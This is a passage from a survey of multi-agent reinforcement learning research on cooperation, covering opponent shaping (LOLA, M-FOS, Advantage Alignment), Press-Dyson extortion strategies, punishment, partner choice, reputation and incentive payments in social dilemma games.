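This is a game of Chicken. Each designer does best to build an insistent agent if the other designer's agent is flexible, and a flexible one if it is insistent. A flexible agent that gives way to S earns 2 instead of nothing. This exploitation is milder than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where an agent that cooperates with a defector earns less than if it had also defected.

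Stastny and colleagues also argue theoretically that this trade-off is unavoidable in such games. Suppose each agent insists on the standard that favours it by following an equilibrium policy for that standard. In the example, the first agent then cannot earn more than the 2 points it would get under S. If it could, it would gain by abandoning an agreement on S, so that agreement would not be an equilibrium. Likewise, the second agent cannot earn more than the 1 point it would get under B. Together they can earn at most 3 points, although either agreement would give them a total of at least 4. A policy that does better against insistent partners is no longer part of an equilibrium, so at least one agent could gain by changing strategy.

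The argument covers only two-player games with several efficient equilibria that the players rank differently, so it does not show that every flexible agent is exploitable. In a symmetric game, the players can avoid a dispute over which equilibrium to choose by tossing a coin that both can see, a solution that every impartial standard would recommend. The dispute also doesn't arise in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation is the obvious agreement.

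Even in broader settings, an agent can adapt to its opponents to some extent and still protect itself. *Balancing adaptability and non-exploitability in repeated games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2022) describes an algorithm, LAFF, that adapts to several classes of opponent. If LAFF finds evidence of exploitation, it switches to a policy that enforces a fair solution, which removes the opponent's incentive to exploit it. But the designer has to define "fair", and LAFF might wrongly treat an opponent with a different definition as an exploiter.

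Adaptation has limits even when exploitation is not the problem. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) proves that in some repeated games, for any strategy a learner uses, there is an adaptive partner with whom it earns less than the best of a fixed set of expert strategies would have earned.

### Reciprocity without access to a partner's rewards

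Designers using amTFT need to know both players' rewards to train its cooperative policy. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, remove that requirement. Their agent learns a function Q(own action, partner's action), which estimates its own future reward. It then swaps the two actions to guess how good the situation is for its partner. The cooperative policy maximises

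Q(own action, partner's action) + α × Q(partner's predicted reply, own action)

where a separate model predicts the reply. To learn a punishing policy, the agent subtracts the last term instead of adding it. The swap makes sense only if both players have the same available actions and broadly similar goals, although the method also worked when the players' payoffs differed in size.

The agent keeps a running total of how much worse its partner's actions are than it would expect from a cooperator. When the total passes a threshold, the agent punishes the partner for a fixed number of steps, then resets the total and cooperates again.

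Morri and colleagues tested the method against a selfish agent trained with PPO. Their Prisoner's Dilemma had T = 4 and otherwise the same payoffs as the running example. Without the switching rule, the cooperative agent earned 0.7 points a round and the PPO agent earned 3.7. These scores are close to the 0 and 4 that an unconditional cooperator and a permanent defector would earn against each other.

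The next table shows the pair's combined reward once the agent could switch policies.

| Game | Two PPO agents | PPO with a frozen switching agent | PPO with a learning switching agent | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 | 6 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 | 8 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 | 20 |

In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10, and whoever names the lower number earns a bonus at the other's expense.

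In the tests with a frozen agent, a selfish partner trained against a fixed policy, which is close to the direct test of exploitability described earlier. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the PPO agent learned to cooperate almost always. It could hardly have been exploiting its partner, because the combined reward falls from 6 to 4 whenever only one player defects.

However, PPO is only one learning algorithm, and a more capable partner might learn to stay just below the threshold. Morri and colleagues also did not test the switching agent against a permanent defector, which could cheat it again after every punishment, just as it could cheat amTFT.

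Switching helped less in a two-player version of Cleanup where agents can zap each other out of action for five rounds. Two PPO agents earned a combined reward of 14. A PPO agent and a switching agent earned 16, and a PPO agent and one that always used its cooperative policy earned 18, but the results varied too much to rank the pairs with confidence. The PPO agent cleaned more when paired with the switching agent. But the switching agent attempted about twice as many zaps as the purely cooperative one, and a zapped agent can't clean.

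*Foolproof Cooperative Learning* (Jacq, Perolat and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm that learns to cooperate with copies of itself and that selfish learners cannot profitably exploit in repeated symmetric games. Morri and colleagues point out that the algorithm requires agents to see one another's actions and rewards.

*Kant-Q* (November 2026) gives up some of this protection for simpler learning and cooperation even in single-round games. When both players move at once in a single round, an agent that cooperates with a defector cannot retaliate.

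In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) try to make punishment less wasteful. Their agents vary how likely they are to punish, and how harshly, depending on the severity of the defection. The method outperformed earlier ones in several sequential social dilemmas.

An agent can also watch how its partner learns. *Towards cooperation in learning games* introduces *learning tit-for-tat*, in which agents follow a plan for improving their joint welfare and punish a partner whose learning appears to depart from it. In two sequential social dilemmas, these agents cooperated with copies of themselves and mostly avoided being exploited by learners that defected.

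## Does learning to influence how partners learn prevent exploitation?

In *opponent shaping*, an agent chooses its behaviour to influence what its co-player learns. It can protect itself by teaching a selfish partner that defection leads to lower reward. But it can also teach a partner to accept an unfair deal, so a good shaper is hard to exploit and may well exploit others.

The rule-based agents described earlier also discourage cheating, but their designers hand-coded the punishment. A shaper has to learn to punish cheating while pursuing only its own reward.

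### The LOLA update

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the shaping method LOLA. They compare it with a *naive learner*, which treats its partner's policy as fixed. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ the agents' expected returns. At each step, a naive learner changes θ₁ by

δ ∇₁V₁

where the gradient ∇₁V₁ is the direction in which small changes to θ₁ raise V₁ fastest, and δ sets the step size.

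A LOLA agent instead tries to raise the return it will get after its partner has taken one naive learning step of size η. This adds a second term:

δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

Here ∇₂V₁ measures how the partner's policy affects agent 1's return, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how agent 1's policy affects the direction in which the partner learns. Their product is the change in θ₁ that makes the partner's learning raise agent 1's return the most.

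Foerster and colleagues used a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each agent gets −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator −3. Cooperating therefore always lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. Agent 1 cooperates with probability p after its partner cooperates and q after its partner defects. Ignoring discounting, the partner learns to cooperate only if p − q is above one half, the ratio of that loss to that gain, as in Wolfe and Plotkin's model. If the partner doesn't reciprocate, the naive term pushes both p and q down. The LOLA term pushes p up and q down, because a wider gap makes the partner learn to cooperate. Tit-for-tat has the widest possible gap, with p = 1 and q = 0.

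With exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81 per cent and averaged −1.06 a round. Pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 because they defected almost constantly. When the agents had to estimate gradients from sampled games, LOLA pairs averaged −1.17. In Coins, about 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. This share fell to about 60 per cent when they had to infer their partner's policy from its behaviour instead of reading its parameters.

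When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent earned −1.28 and the learner earned −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners playing each other, but the LOLA agent gained more.

Foerster and colleagues also tried to exploit LOLA with a second-order version that anticipates a LOLA step instead of a naive one. It scored −1.17 and LOLA scored −1.14, both worse than the scores of two ordinary LOLA agents playing each other. Foerster and colleagues warned that an adversary that searches more widely than small gradient steps allow might succeed.

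### A strategy that extorts

Five years earlier, Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, had shown how far one player can control another's incentives. They found strategies that fix a linear relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other player does. With the running payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), one of them works as follows:

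| Previous round | Probability that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

It enforces the relation

extortioner's score − 1 = 3 × (partner's score − 1)

so the extortioner gains three times as much over mutual defection as its partner does. Press and Dyson call the 3 the extortion factor.

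The best reported scores are 3.73 for the extortioner and 1.91 for its partner. Against a partner that always cooperates, the extortioner settles into cooperating in 7 of every 11 rounds, so it averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11, or 3.73, and the partner averages (7 × 3)/11 = 21/11, or 1.91.

The partner goes along because it can raise its own score only by raising the pair's total. Mutual defection gives the pair 2 points in total, every other outcome gives 5 or 6, and the partner gets a quarter of anything above 2. A learner that follows its own reward gradient therefore tends to end up cooperating fully, even though it scores less than two-thirds of what it would under fair cooperation.

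An extortioner is also well protected against exploitation. If it starts by cooperating with a partner that always defects, it cooperates in two rounds on average and then defects in every later round. It would score almost as well as tit-for-tat, which cooperates once, on a test that only pairs agents with defectors.

Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family, with a factor of 1. It forces equal scores, and the only equal scores that the extortioner's relation allows are 1 and 1, so tit-for-tat avoids extortion but gets no cooperation. A partner can also refuse to cooperate in the hope of better terms, as in an ultimatum game, but Press and Dyson note that this fails if the extortioner never reconsiders. *Outlearning extortioners* proposes "unbending" strategies to foster fairness against such players.

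Two extortioners also get only 1 point each when they play each other, which matters once the strategy becomes common. According to *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), extortion does very well head to head but poorly in large evolving populations, where strategies that forgive defection replace it. People do give in to extortion, though, as shown in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, where computer players used either extortionate or generous strategies against human subjects. Extortion earned more when the games were long enough and the subjects knew they faced a computer. More than half of the extortioners averaged more than the reward for mutual cooperation.

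### What long-horizon shapers do to simpler learners

LOLA looks one learning step ahead, and *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) extended that horizon to a hundred steps. Its method, M-FOS, treats the partner's whole learning process as one long game. In each move, M-FOS chooses a policy for the next episode, and the partner plays that episode and then updates its own policy. M-FOS learns by trial and error to maximise its total return over all the updates, so it doesn't need the partner's learning rule.

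The table gives average scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Foerster's payoffs, where mutual cooperation is worth −1 and mutual defection −2.

| First agent | Second agent | First earns | Second earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | Naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | Naive learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS | Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS | LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
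| M-FOS | M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

The naive learner ended up with less than the −2 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. A fixed extortion strategy can't push a partner below that payoff. M-FOS did so by playing tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated, then alternating between an extortionate policy and plain defection faster than the learner could adjust. When Lu and colleagues made the partner best-respond immediately to each new policy, M-FOS settled on a strategy close to Press and Dyson's extortion and earned −0.71.

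M-FOS also exploited LOLA, as Foerster and colleagues had feared someone might, but only when it searched for its policy with a genetic algorithm. The table shows results for this method, the better of the two. With the other method, PPO, M-FOS earned −1.03 against LOLA's −1.02, which looks like ordinary cooperation, so a tester who had tried only PPO would have concluded that LOLA was safe.

The same pattern appeared in Coins, where M-FOS earned 44.26 and its PPO partner earned −24.62. Two PPO agents paired with each other earned 4.25 each. M-FOS had taught its partner to take M-FOS's coins less often.

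Two agents that each try to shape the other's learning may not cooperate. In a game of Chicken where each driver loses 100 points in a crash, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −85.96 because each drove straight ahead to make the other swerve. *COLA* (2022) describes LOLA agents as "arrogant" because each assumes it can shape the other without having to adapt in turn. Pairs of M-FOS agents did cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but Lu and colleagues had first trained them against naive learners and gradually introduced other M-FOS agents.

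### Why mutual extortion can end in cooperation

An extortioner's policy rewards its partner for cooperating, even if the partner is another extortioner. Suppose two agents both use the factor-3 strategy and are stuck in mutual defection. If either becomes slightly more willing to cooperate after a round of defection, the pair's total payoff rises and that agent gets a quarter of the gain. Neither gains by demanding more, because the other responds by withholding cooperation. Each therefore has a reason to cooperate more, and as both do, the unfair terms disappear.

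*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) traced this process in experiments. The experiments used Foerster's payoffs with 2 added to each, so mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1. Naive learners see only the current episode and update their policies between episodes. *Learning-aware* agents see a record of many episodes, so they can observe how a partner changes.

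Learning-aware agents trained against naive ones learned to extort them, even when they started from constant defection. The learned policies were close to Press and Dyson's extortion strategies. When two of these extortioners then trained against each other, they began to cooperate.

A designer can also combine the two stages. Meulemans and colleagues trained four learning-aware agents in a mixed pool, where each had a 75 per cent chance of meeting a naive learner and otherwise met another learning-aware agent. Without being told which kind they faced, the agents learned to cooperate with one another and extort the naive learners. When the pool contained no naive learners, the learning-aware agents defected. No partner then visibly changes its policy from one episode to the next, so an agent has no evidence that reciprocity would teach a partner to cooperate.

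This is an uncomfortable kind of cooperation. The naive learners make it possible, and they are also the ones who get exploited.

The analysis also explains LOLA's success. LOLA simulates a naive learner that starts from its partner's actual policy. After a few simulated steps, the learner still resembles another LOLA agent, and pairs of LOLA agents cooperate. After 20 steps, the learner no longer resembles one, and LOLA learns mainly to extort. Pairs of these extorting agents earned little. When Meulemans and colleagues froze one of their policies and trained a new naive learner against it, the learner ended up cooperating on unfair terms.

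For larger networks, Meulemans and colleagues derived a learning rule called COALA-PG. A naive learner usually updates from a batch of B parallel games, so an action in one game has only a small effect on the update but then affects all B games. COALA-PG gives each action credit for

(1/B) × reward in the rest of this episode + average reward across all B games in later episodes

The M-FOS rule leaves out the 1/B factor in the first part, so immediate reward outweighs the long-run effect on the partner. Agents trained by this rule with the same networks and the same mixed pool ended up defecting.

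The researchers also tested COALA-PG in a two-player version of Cleanup on a 20-square grid. COALA-PG agents got naive partners to do more cleaning and to zap them less. The naive partners still earned more than they did with agents trained by the other methods. Pairs of COALA-PG agents shared the cleaning more evenly than pairs trained by those methods.

### Adapting within a single episode

The mixed pool needs naive learners that update their networks while a shaper watches. Weis and colleagues replaced them with agents that adapt without any update. Their agents use sequence models, networks that read the whole record of an episode and can adjust to a partner as it unfolds. This is *in-context* learning. As described earlier, the agents cooperated after spending half their training with randomly generated partners. Weis and colleagues took the process apart in three steps, using 100-round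 games with the same payoffs as Meulemans and colleagues:

1. They trained an agent only against random partners whose moves depended on the previous round. It learned to work out what kind of partner it had and move to a best response within the episode.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it.
3. They trained two of the resulting extortioners against each other. Both became more cooperative, first within episodes and then over the course of training.

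The second step tests exploitability directly, which most of the studies in earlier sections did not do. The adaptive agent was exploited, to a degree that depended on the algorithm. With a method that plans using a learned model of the game, the new agent earned about 0.9 a round, more than its partner but slightly less than the 1 it would get from mutual cooperation. With A2C, a standard actor-critic method, it earned about 1.25. In the third step, the A2C agents moved towards cooperation at first, but some runs later collapsed into defection.

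Telling the agents who their partner was also led to mutual defection. An agent with that information can look up how to treat each partner, so it never learns to adapt, and other learners cannot shape it. Baker's agents likewise learned to reciprocate only when unsure about their partners' preferences.

Cooperation in this design arises because agents can be exploited, since other agents would have no reason to reward an agent they could not extort. It is unclear how exploitable the finished agents are, because Weis and colleagues trained an exploiter against the agent from the first step but not against the cooperative agents from the mixed pool.

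### A cheaper form of shaping

LOLA has to calculate second derivatives, and M-FOS and COALA-PG have to play through long stretches of a partner's learning. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduce shaping to a small change in an action's *advantage*, the amount by which its reward beats an actor-critic agent's estimate. Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's advantage at step t with

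A₁(t) + βγ × [sum over earlier steps k of γ^(t−k) A₁(k)] × A₂(t)

where A₂(t) is the partner's advantage and β sets the strength of the shaping. The sum in brackets is positive if the interaction has recently gone better than expected for agent 1.

Suppose βγ is 1 and an action has an advantage of −0.5 for agent 1 and +1 for its partner. If the sum in brackets is 2, the modified advantage is −0.5 + 2 = 1.5, and agent 1 learns to help. If the sum is −2, the modified advantage is −2.5, and agent 1 learns not to help. The sum works like a social preference whose weight turns negative when the agent is doing badly, while a fixed SVO angle keeps the same weight however the partner behaves.

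The derivation assumes that the partner tries to maximise its own return and takes an action more often the more that action is worth to it. Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA's update has a similar form under certain conditions. They also prove that the extra term vanishes at any Nash equilibrium. This keeps good equilibria stable, but mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the term can't move agents away from it once they have settled there.

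In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the method's agents learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat. In Coins, they cooperated with copies of themselves and with unconditional cooperators, and permanent defectors did not exploit them. The contrast with prosocial rewards was clearest in a bargaining game. PPO agents trained on the sum of both rewards did well together, but selfish PPO agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents also did well together, and they resisted exploitation by a permanent defector.

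The hardest test was a seven-player version of Harvest from Melting Pot, with five copies of the trained agent and two greedy bots. On a scale where random play scores 0 and Melting Pot's exploiter scores 1, Advantage Alignment averaged 1.63. No other method scored above 0.94, and PPO agents trained on summed rewards scored 0.39. The 1.63 comes from the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may do worse. The defectors in these tests were fixed policies or agents trained elsewhere, and Duque and colleagues did not train a new co-player against their frozen agents.

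Aghajohari, Duque and other colleagues have since applied the method to language models, in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*.

### What shaping depends on

Shaping works only on partners that learn, so a shaper can't change a permanent defector's behavior and has to rely on its own trained policy. That policy is often close to tit-for-tat, which limits the shaper's losses. A partner that learns in an unexpected way is harder to handle, because LOLA has to assume a step size for its partner and M-FOS learned to exploit the particular learners it trained against.

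An agent's speed of adaptation also affects whether it is exploited. In the experiments of both Meulemans and Weis, the agent that adapted quickly conceded to the one whose policy stayed fixed. This gives agents an incentive to commit to harsh terms first, as in the game of Chicken, especially against a partner that always adapts.

The outcome also depends on the training mix, as it did when Hughes and colleagues used guilt. Meulemans and colleagues had to choose the share of naive learners. When they repaired LOLA by mixing in the ordinary gradient, the weight on the shaping part ranged from 100 per cent with one simulated step to 40 per cent with 20. A designer who gets the balance wrong may produce extortioners or defectors instead of cooperators.

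Most of the evidence comes from two-player games with very few actions. Weis and colleagues used only the Prisoner's Dilemma. Even in the 20-square Cleanup, naive learners starting from scratch would have learned too slowly for a shaper to observe the effect, so Meulemans and colleagues initialized the naive learners in the mixed pool as copies of the trained agents.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a many-player version of Advantage Alignment, with one shaping term for each co-player. Every term contains the same sum, which measures only how well the agent itself has done. If one member of a group defects and the agent's returns fall, the formula therefore turns the agent against the cooperators as much as against the defector. The agent's network might still learn to tell them apart, but the shaping terms don't help it do so.

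## Do punishment, reputation and choice of partner protect cooperators?

The rules of the setting can also protect cooperators by letting agents fine one another, choose partners, see how others have behaved or pay for help. Somebody usually has to give something up to provide these protections, and an agent that cooperates may still leave that to others.

### Who pays for punishment?

Fining others in Harvest reduced the envious agent's own reward but benefited the whole group. A selfish agent has an incentive to cooperate but leave the fining to others, a problem called the *second-order dilemma*.

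Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, analysed it in a one-round public goods game with ten agents. Each agent chooses one of four roles:

- A contributor pays 1 point towards a shared good.
- A punisher also contributes, and pays extra to fine defectors.
- A defector shares the good without contributing.
- A nonparticipant stays out and gets 1 point.

Everyone who takes part receives 3 points multiplied by the share of participants who contribute. A defector loses 2 points multiplied by the share of punishers in the group, and a punisher loses 0.35 points multiplied by the share of defectors. The table applies these rules to two groups.

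| Group | Defector earns | Contributor earns | Punisher earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 punishers, 2 contributors, 2 defectors | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.33 |
| 4 punishers, 4 contributors, 2 defectors | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.33 |

In the first group, agents gain nothing by defecting. But contributors earn slightly more than punishers, so punishers have a reason to stop punishing. Once two of them stop, defectors earn the most. Dong and colleagues prove that learning favours contributing over punishing as long as there is any chance that others will defect. In their analysis, no starting mix of roles led to stable cooperation.

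The population can cycle between contributing, defecting and staying out. Defectors replace contributors until fewer than a third of the participants contribute, and then staying out earns more than taking part. When nearly everyone has left, a lone contributor earns 3 − 1 = 2 points, so contributing becomes attractive again and the cycle restarts.

One solution is to fine contributors who don't punish. This creates what Dong and colleagues call a "safe region", a set of starting mixes of strategies from which the population learns to cooperate. However, with their settings, a contributor who merely doesn't punish pays the same fine as a defector.

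The researchers' own solution is *homophily*, the tendency of similar individuals to behave alike. Contributors and punishers both contribute, so the researchers push them to treat defectors the same way. In the model, players in the less common of these two roles switch to the other with probability 0.2. This restores the safe region and makes it larger than it is when contributors are fined.

Cooperation still depends on the population's starting mix. If contributors outnumber punishers, the same pressure turns punishers into contributors. Strengthening the pressure enlarges the set of starting mixes that sustain cooperation, but only to about 40 per cent of all possible mixes. Some populations that start outside that set still cycle forever.

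Dong and colleagues then tested homophily in Cleanup and Harvest, where agents learned whether to reward, punish or ignore each co-player. Sending a reward or punishment cost a tenth of its effect. An extra training term penalised agents that had behaved alike, for example by cleaning similar amounts, but treated others differently. The researchers describe four stages of learning in five-player Cleanup:

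| Training steps | What happened |
|---|---|
| Up to 2.0 million | Agents explored and occasionally rewarded cleaners |
| 2.0 to 3.3 million | Some apple pickers paid cleaners while others left the payments to them, and returns went up and down |
| 3.3 to 3.9 million | More apple pickers rewarded cleaners and punished agents that stood by the waste without cleaning |
| After 3.9 million | Three agents picked apples and paid the other two to clean |

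Without the homophily term, performance dropped sharply, especially in larger groups. But every agent in these experiments had the term. Dong and colleagues did not test a newcomer without it, which could clean or pick apples like the others but never give up any of its own reward to reward or punish them. Their solution may therefore need a uniform population, as guilt does.

### Punishment that gives up, and punishment that is compulsory

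Tang and colleagues limit the losses from punishment by having agents punish less when it isn't working. The agents track how often each co-player defects, and become less likely to punish a co-player with each period in which its defections don't decrease.

In one public goods game, each of five agents can contribute 1 point and gets back 0.6 of it. A contributor therefore loses 0.4 points overall, so contributing is the better choice if each of the other four agents would fine a non-contributor more than 0.1. In experiments, cooperation was complete with fines of at least 0.3, even when punishers lost up to 1.4 points by fining. With fines of 0.2, it was complete only if they lost no more than 0.4.

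The method is weak against a defector that never changes. The other agents mostly stop punishing the defector because punishment has no effect on its behavior, which preserves their own reward but lets it keep free riding. The method also sidesteps the second-order dilemma, because a formula determines when agents punish and they can't learn to leave punishment to others.

*The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) also makes sanctions compulsory. Each group has a table that specifies how much an agent in one role must reward or punish an agent in another. An evolutionary search keeps changes to the table that raise the group's average reward. The resulting tables made agents in high-reward roles give some of their reward to agents in necessary but low-reward ones. Yaman and colleagues justify the compulsion by assuming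 a further norm that everyone must sanction as the group requires. They also point out that compulsory sanctions can teach a group any behaviour, including a harmful one.

A punishment stage can still raise contributions substantially. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports on a language model trained on collective rewards. In a public goods game without punishment, the model's contributions peaked at 81 per cent during training, fell to 31 per cent and recovered only to between 50 and 53 per cent. With a punishment stage, they stayed between 94 and 97 per cent.

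### Choosing a partner

If agents can choose their partners, a defector may miss out on future games without anyone giving up reward to punish it. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) tested this with selfish agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma where T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. In each round, every agent saw what all the others had done in their last game and chose one to play against. The agents used Q-learning, which estimates the future reward from each available action.

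With random pairing, the agents learned to defect. With partner choice, they went through these stages, averaged over 14 runs:

| Episodes | What agents learned |
|---|---|
| Up to 2,500 | To defect, since they could not yet choose partners well |
| 2,500 to 5,000 | To pick agents that had just cooperated, and usually defect on them |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | To retaliate, so that exploitation fell and mutual cooperation rose |
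| After 10,000 | To cooperate in most games, with a stable majority of cooperative outcomes from about 15,000 |

By episode 10,000, about 90 per cent of the agents that others picked as partners had cooperated in their previous game. Most agents ended up playing something like tit-for-tat.

After punishing a defector, these tit-for-tat players had a defection on their record, so others were less likely to pick them in the next round. Unconditional cooperators kept clean records and earned the most during the third stage, while tit-for-tat players kept the defectors in check. This is the second-order dilemma again, except that punishers lose games instead of paying a fine.

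Partner choice also leaves cooperators exposed because agents in this game can't refuse to play. Even if other agents rarely pick a defector, it can still pick a cooperator. The cooperator earns nothing from that game, which is no worse than sitting out, so it loses time but no points. If S were negative, being picked often could lose a cooperator points.

Chelărescu (2021) warns of another risk in *Deception in Social Learning*: an agent could cooperate to gain a partner's trust so that it can do more damage later. A record of only one move offers little protection against this.

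### When more information helps defectors

Defectors can also use a longer record of their partners' moves to choose whom to exploit. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, gave 32 agents records of their partners' last one, five or ten moves. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator lost 0.3 points when a defector exploited it.

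A defector that saw only a potential partner's last move could not tell an unconditional cooperator from a tit-for-tat player that had just cooperated. Seeing the last five or ten moves made this possible, because the tit-for-tat player's record usually included some retaliation. Defectors then chose unconditional cooperators as partners and left when a partner began to retaliate. Cooperation eventually reached a similar level, but it peaked after about 100,000 rounds instead of 50,000.

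Telling agents exactly who their partner was did more harm. With a one-move record, mutual cooperation fell below 30 per cent of outcomes. Son and colleagues explain that a defector needs to learn only how to treat the partner it picks, whereas a popular cooperator has to learn to retaliate against every defector that picks it. With longer records, agents relied less on identity and mutual cooperation rose above 50 per cent.

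The researchers also removed partner choice and paired agents at random with their neighbours in a network. They generated 100 networks of each of three types. Defection was more common when agents had many neighbours or when only a few links separated any two agents. In one type of random network, most populations ended in complete mutual defection when more than a fifth of all possible links existed.

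An agent with many neighbours is less likely to meet the same strategy several times in a row, so it has less chance to learn that cooperating with a retaliator is rewarding. Short paths also let defection spread quickly. In one network type, networks with shorter paths had more defection even though all had the same average number of neighbours, so the number of neighbours can't fully explain defection. A sparse network imposes no fines, but it limits whom a cooperator can work with, and a defector already among the cooperator's neighbours can still exploit it.

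### Reputations that agents learn to assign

Baker's agents had to form their own opinions by watching others play, and other researchers have given agents fixed rules for judging reputations. Ren, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let agents learn the rules themselves. They placed 400 agents on a grid, each playing a social dilemma with its four neighbours. Their method, Learning with Reputation Reward (LR2), gives each agent two policies:

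1. The *dilemma policy* decides whether to cooperate, given the agent's own reputation and its neighbours'.
2. The *evaluation policy* rates each neighbour as good or bad. It learns from how the ratings change the neighbours' behaviour and what the agent then earns, with a penalty for disagreeing with other agents' ratings.

An agent's reputation is a running average of the ratings it receives, between 0 and 1. The dilemma policy learns from the reward

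game reward × [β + (1 − β) × reputation]

where β is the share that reputation can't affect. Suppose R = 1, T = 1.3 and β = 0.5, and all four neighbours cooperate. Defecting earns 5.2 in the game, but only 2.6 after adjustment if the agent's reputation is 0. Cooperating earns 4, and the agent keeps all of it if its reputation is 1.

The next table shows how often agents cooperated after training in two versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both with R = 1 and P = 0.

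| Agents | T = 1.1, S = −0.1 | T = 1.3, S = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| See only neighbours' past actions | 0% | 0% |
| See reputations, which don't affect reward | 95% | 0% |
| LR2 | 100% | 98% |

In the harder game, cooperation survived only when a bad reputation reduced an agent's reward; seeing reputations was not enough. Cooperators also formed clusters, which helped them withstand defectors while the evaluation policies were still learning. Some agreement about ratings helped, but giving it as much weight as an agent's own earnings could reduce cooperation.

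Rating a neighbour does not lower the rater's reward, so LR2 has no obvious second-order dilemma. But the defector bears the penalty only because the designer made its reward depend on its reputation. An ordinary selfish learner (β = 1) would keep its full 5.2 points, and Ren and colleagues did not add one to a trained LR2 population. The formula also gives victims little protection. A cooperator exploited by defectors bears the full loss if its reputation is perfect and a smaller loss if its reputation is bad.

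### Paying others to cooperate

Agents can reward cooperation as well as punish defection. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, built an agent called LIO that learns how much reward to give each co-player for its actions. After the co-players have learned from these rewards, LIO adjusts them based on whether the new behaviour raises its own reward from the game. Its objective also includes a penalty for the rewards it gives. This is a form of opponent shaping that works through rewards to co-players instead of moves in the game.

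Yang and colleagues tested LIO in a two-player Escape Room, where an agent loses 1 point for pulling the lever that opens the door and earns 10 for leaving through the door. An agent also loses 1 point for moving to the door while it is closed. Ordinary learners never solved the game, but LIO pairs came close to the best possible total of 9. In two-player Cleanup, one LIO agent cleaned while the other picked apples and rewarded the cleaner.

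Payments can also produce unequal cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with Foerster's payoffs, two LIO agents learned to cooperate, but a LIO agent paired with an ordinary learner defected while paying the learner to cooperate. Against a defector, the learner gets −3 by cooperating and −2 by defecting, so it needs a payment of just over 1 point to prefer cooperating. If it receives no more than that, it does barely better than under mutual defection, while the LIO agent nets almost −1 instead of −2.

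In Cleanup, a defector could also get rewards from the apple picker by pretending to clean. Late in training, the picker rewarded even a scripted agent that fired its cleaning beam but missed the waste. Yang and colleagues suggest that the picker no longer distinguished misses from real cleaning because its usual partner had cleaned properly for so long.

### Who exploits whom when agents pay each other?

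Chelărescu (2021), in *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured exploitation among both the givers and the recipients of these payments. An agent counts as exploited if its game rewards and payments add up to less than it would have earned as an independent selfish learner.

In a version of Escape Room where the door was worth only 1.1 points, independent learners did not move and earned 0. With LIO, one agent learned to pull the lever in return for rewards from the other. The other then stopped giving rewards, but the first kept pulling the lever at a loss.

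In Cleanup, the sender lost out instead. The cleaner earned about 100 points and the apple picker that sent it reward ended with −60, whereas independent learners earned about 5 each. Whenever the apple picker tried sending less, the cleaner stopped working. Chelărescu concludes that the agents failed to find a fair transfer in either game.

The proposed remedy is an extra action that lets an agent reject rewards from other agents. In Escape Room, this stopped both the exploitation and the cooperation, and both agents went back to earning 0. The payoffs left little room for a deal, since the lever puller needed at least 1 point and the other agent could give at most 1.1. In Cleanup, rejection wouldn't help the sender and could make things worse, because a sender still loses points for a reward that the recipient rejects.

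Agents can also use payments to encourage harmful behaviour. In *Deception in Social Learning*, Chelărescu describes how an agent with an unlimited budget could pay others in Harvest to avoid exploring, and then keep most of the apples.

### Binding contracts

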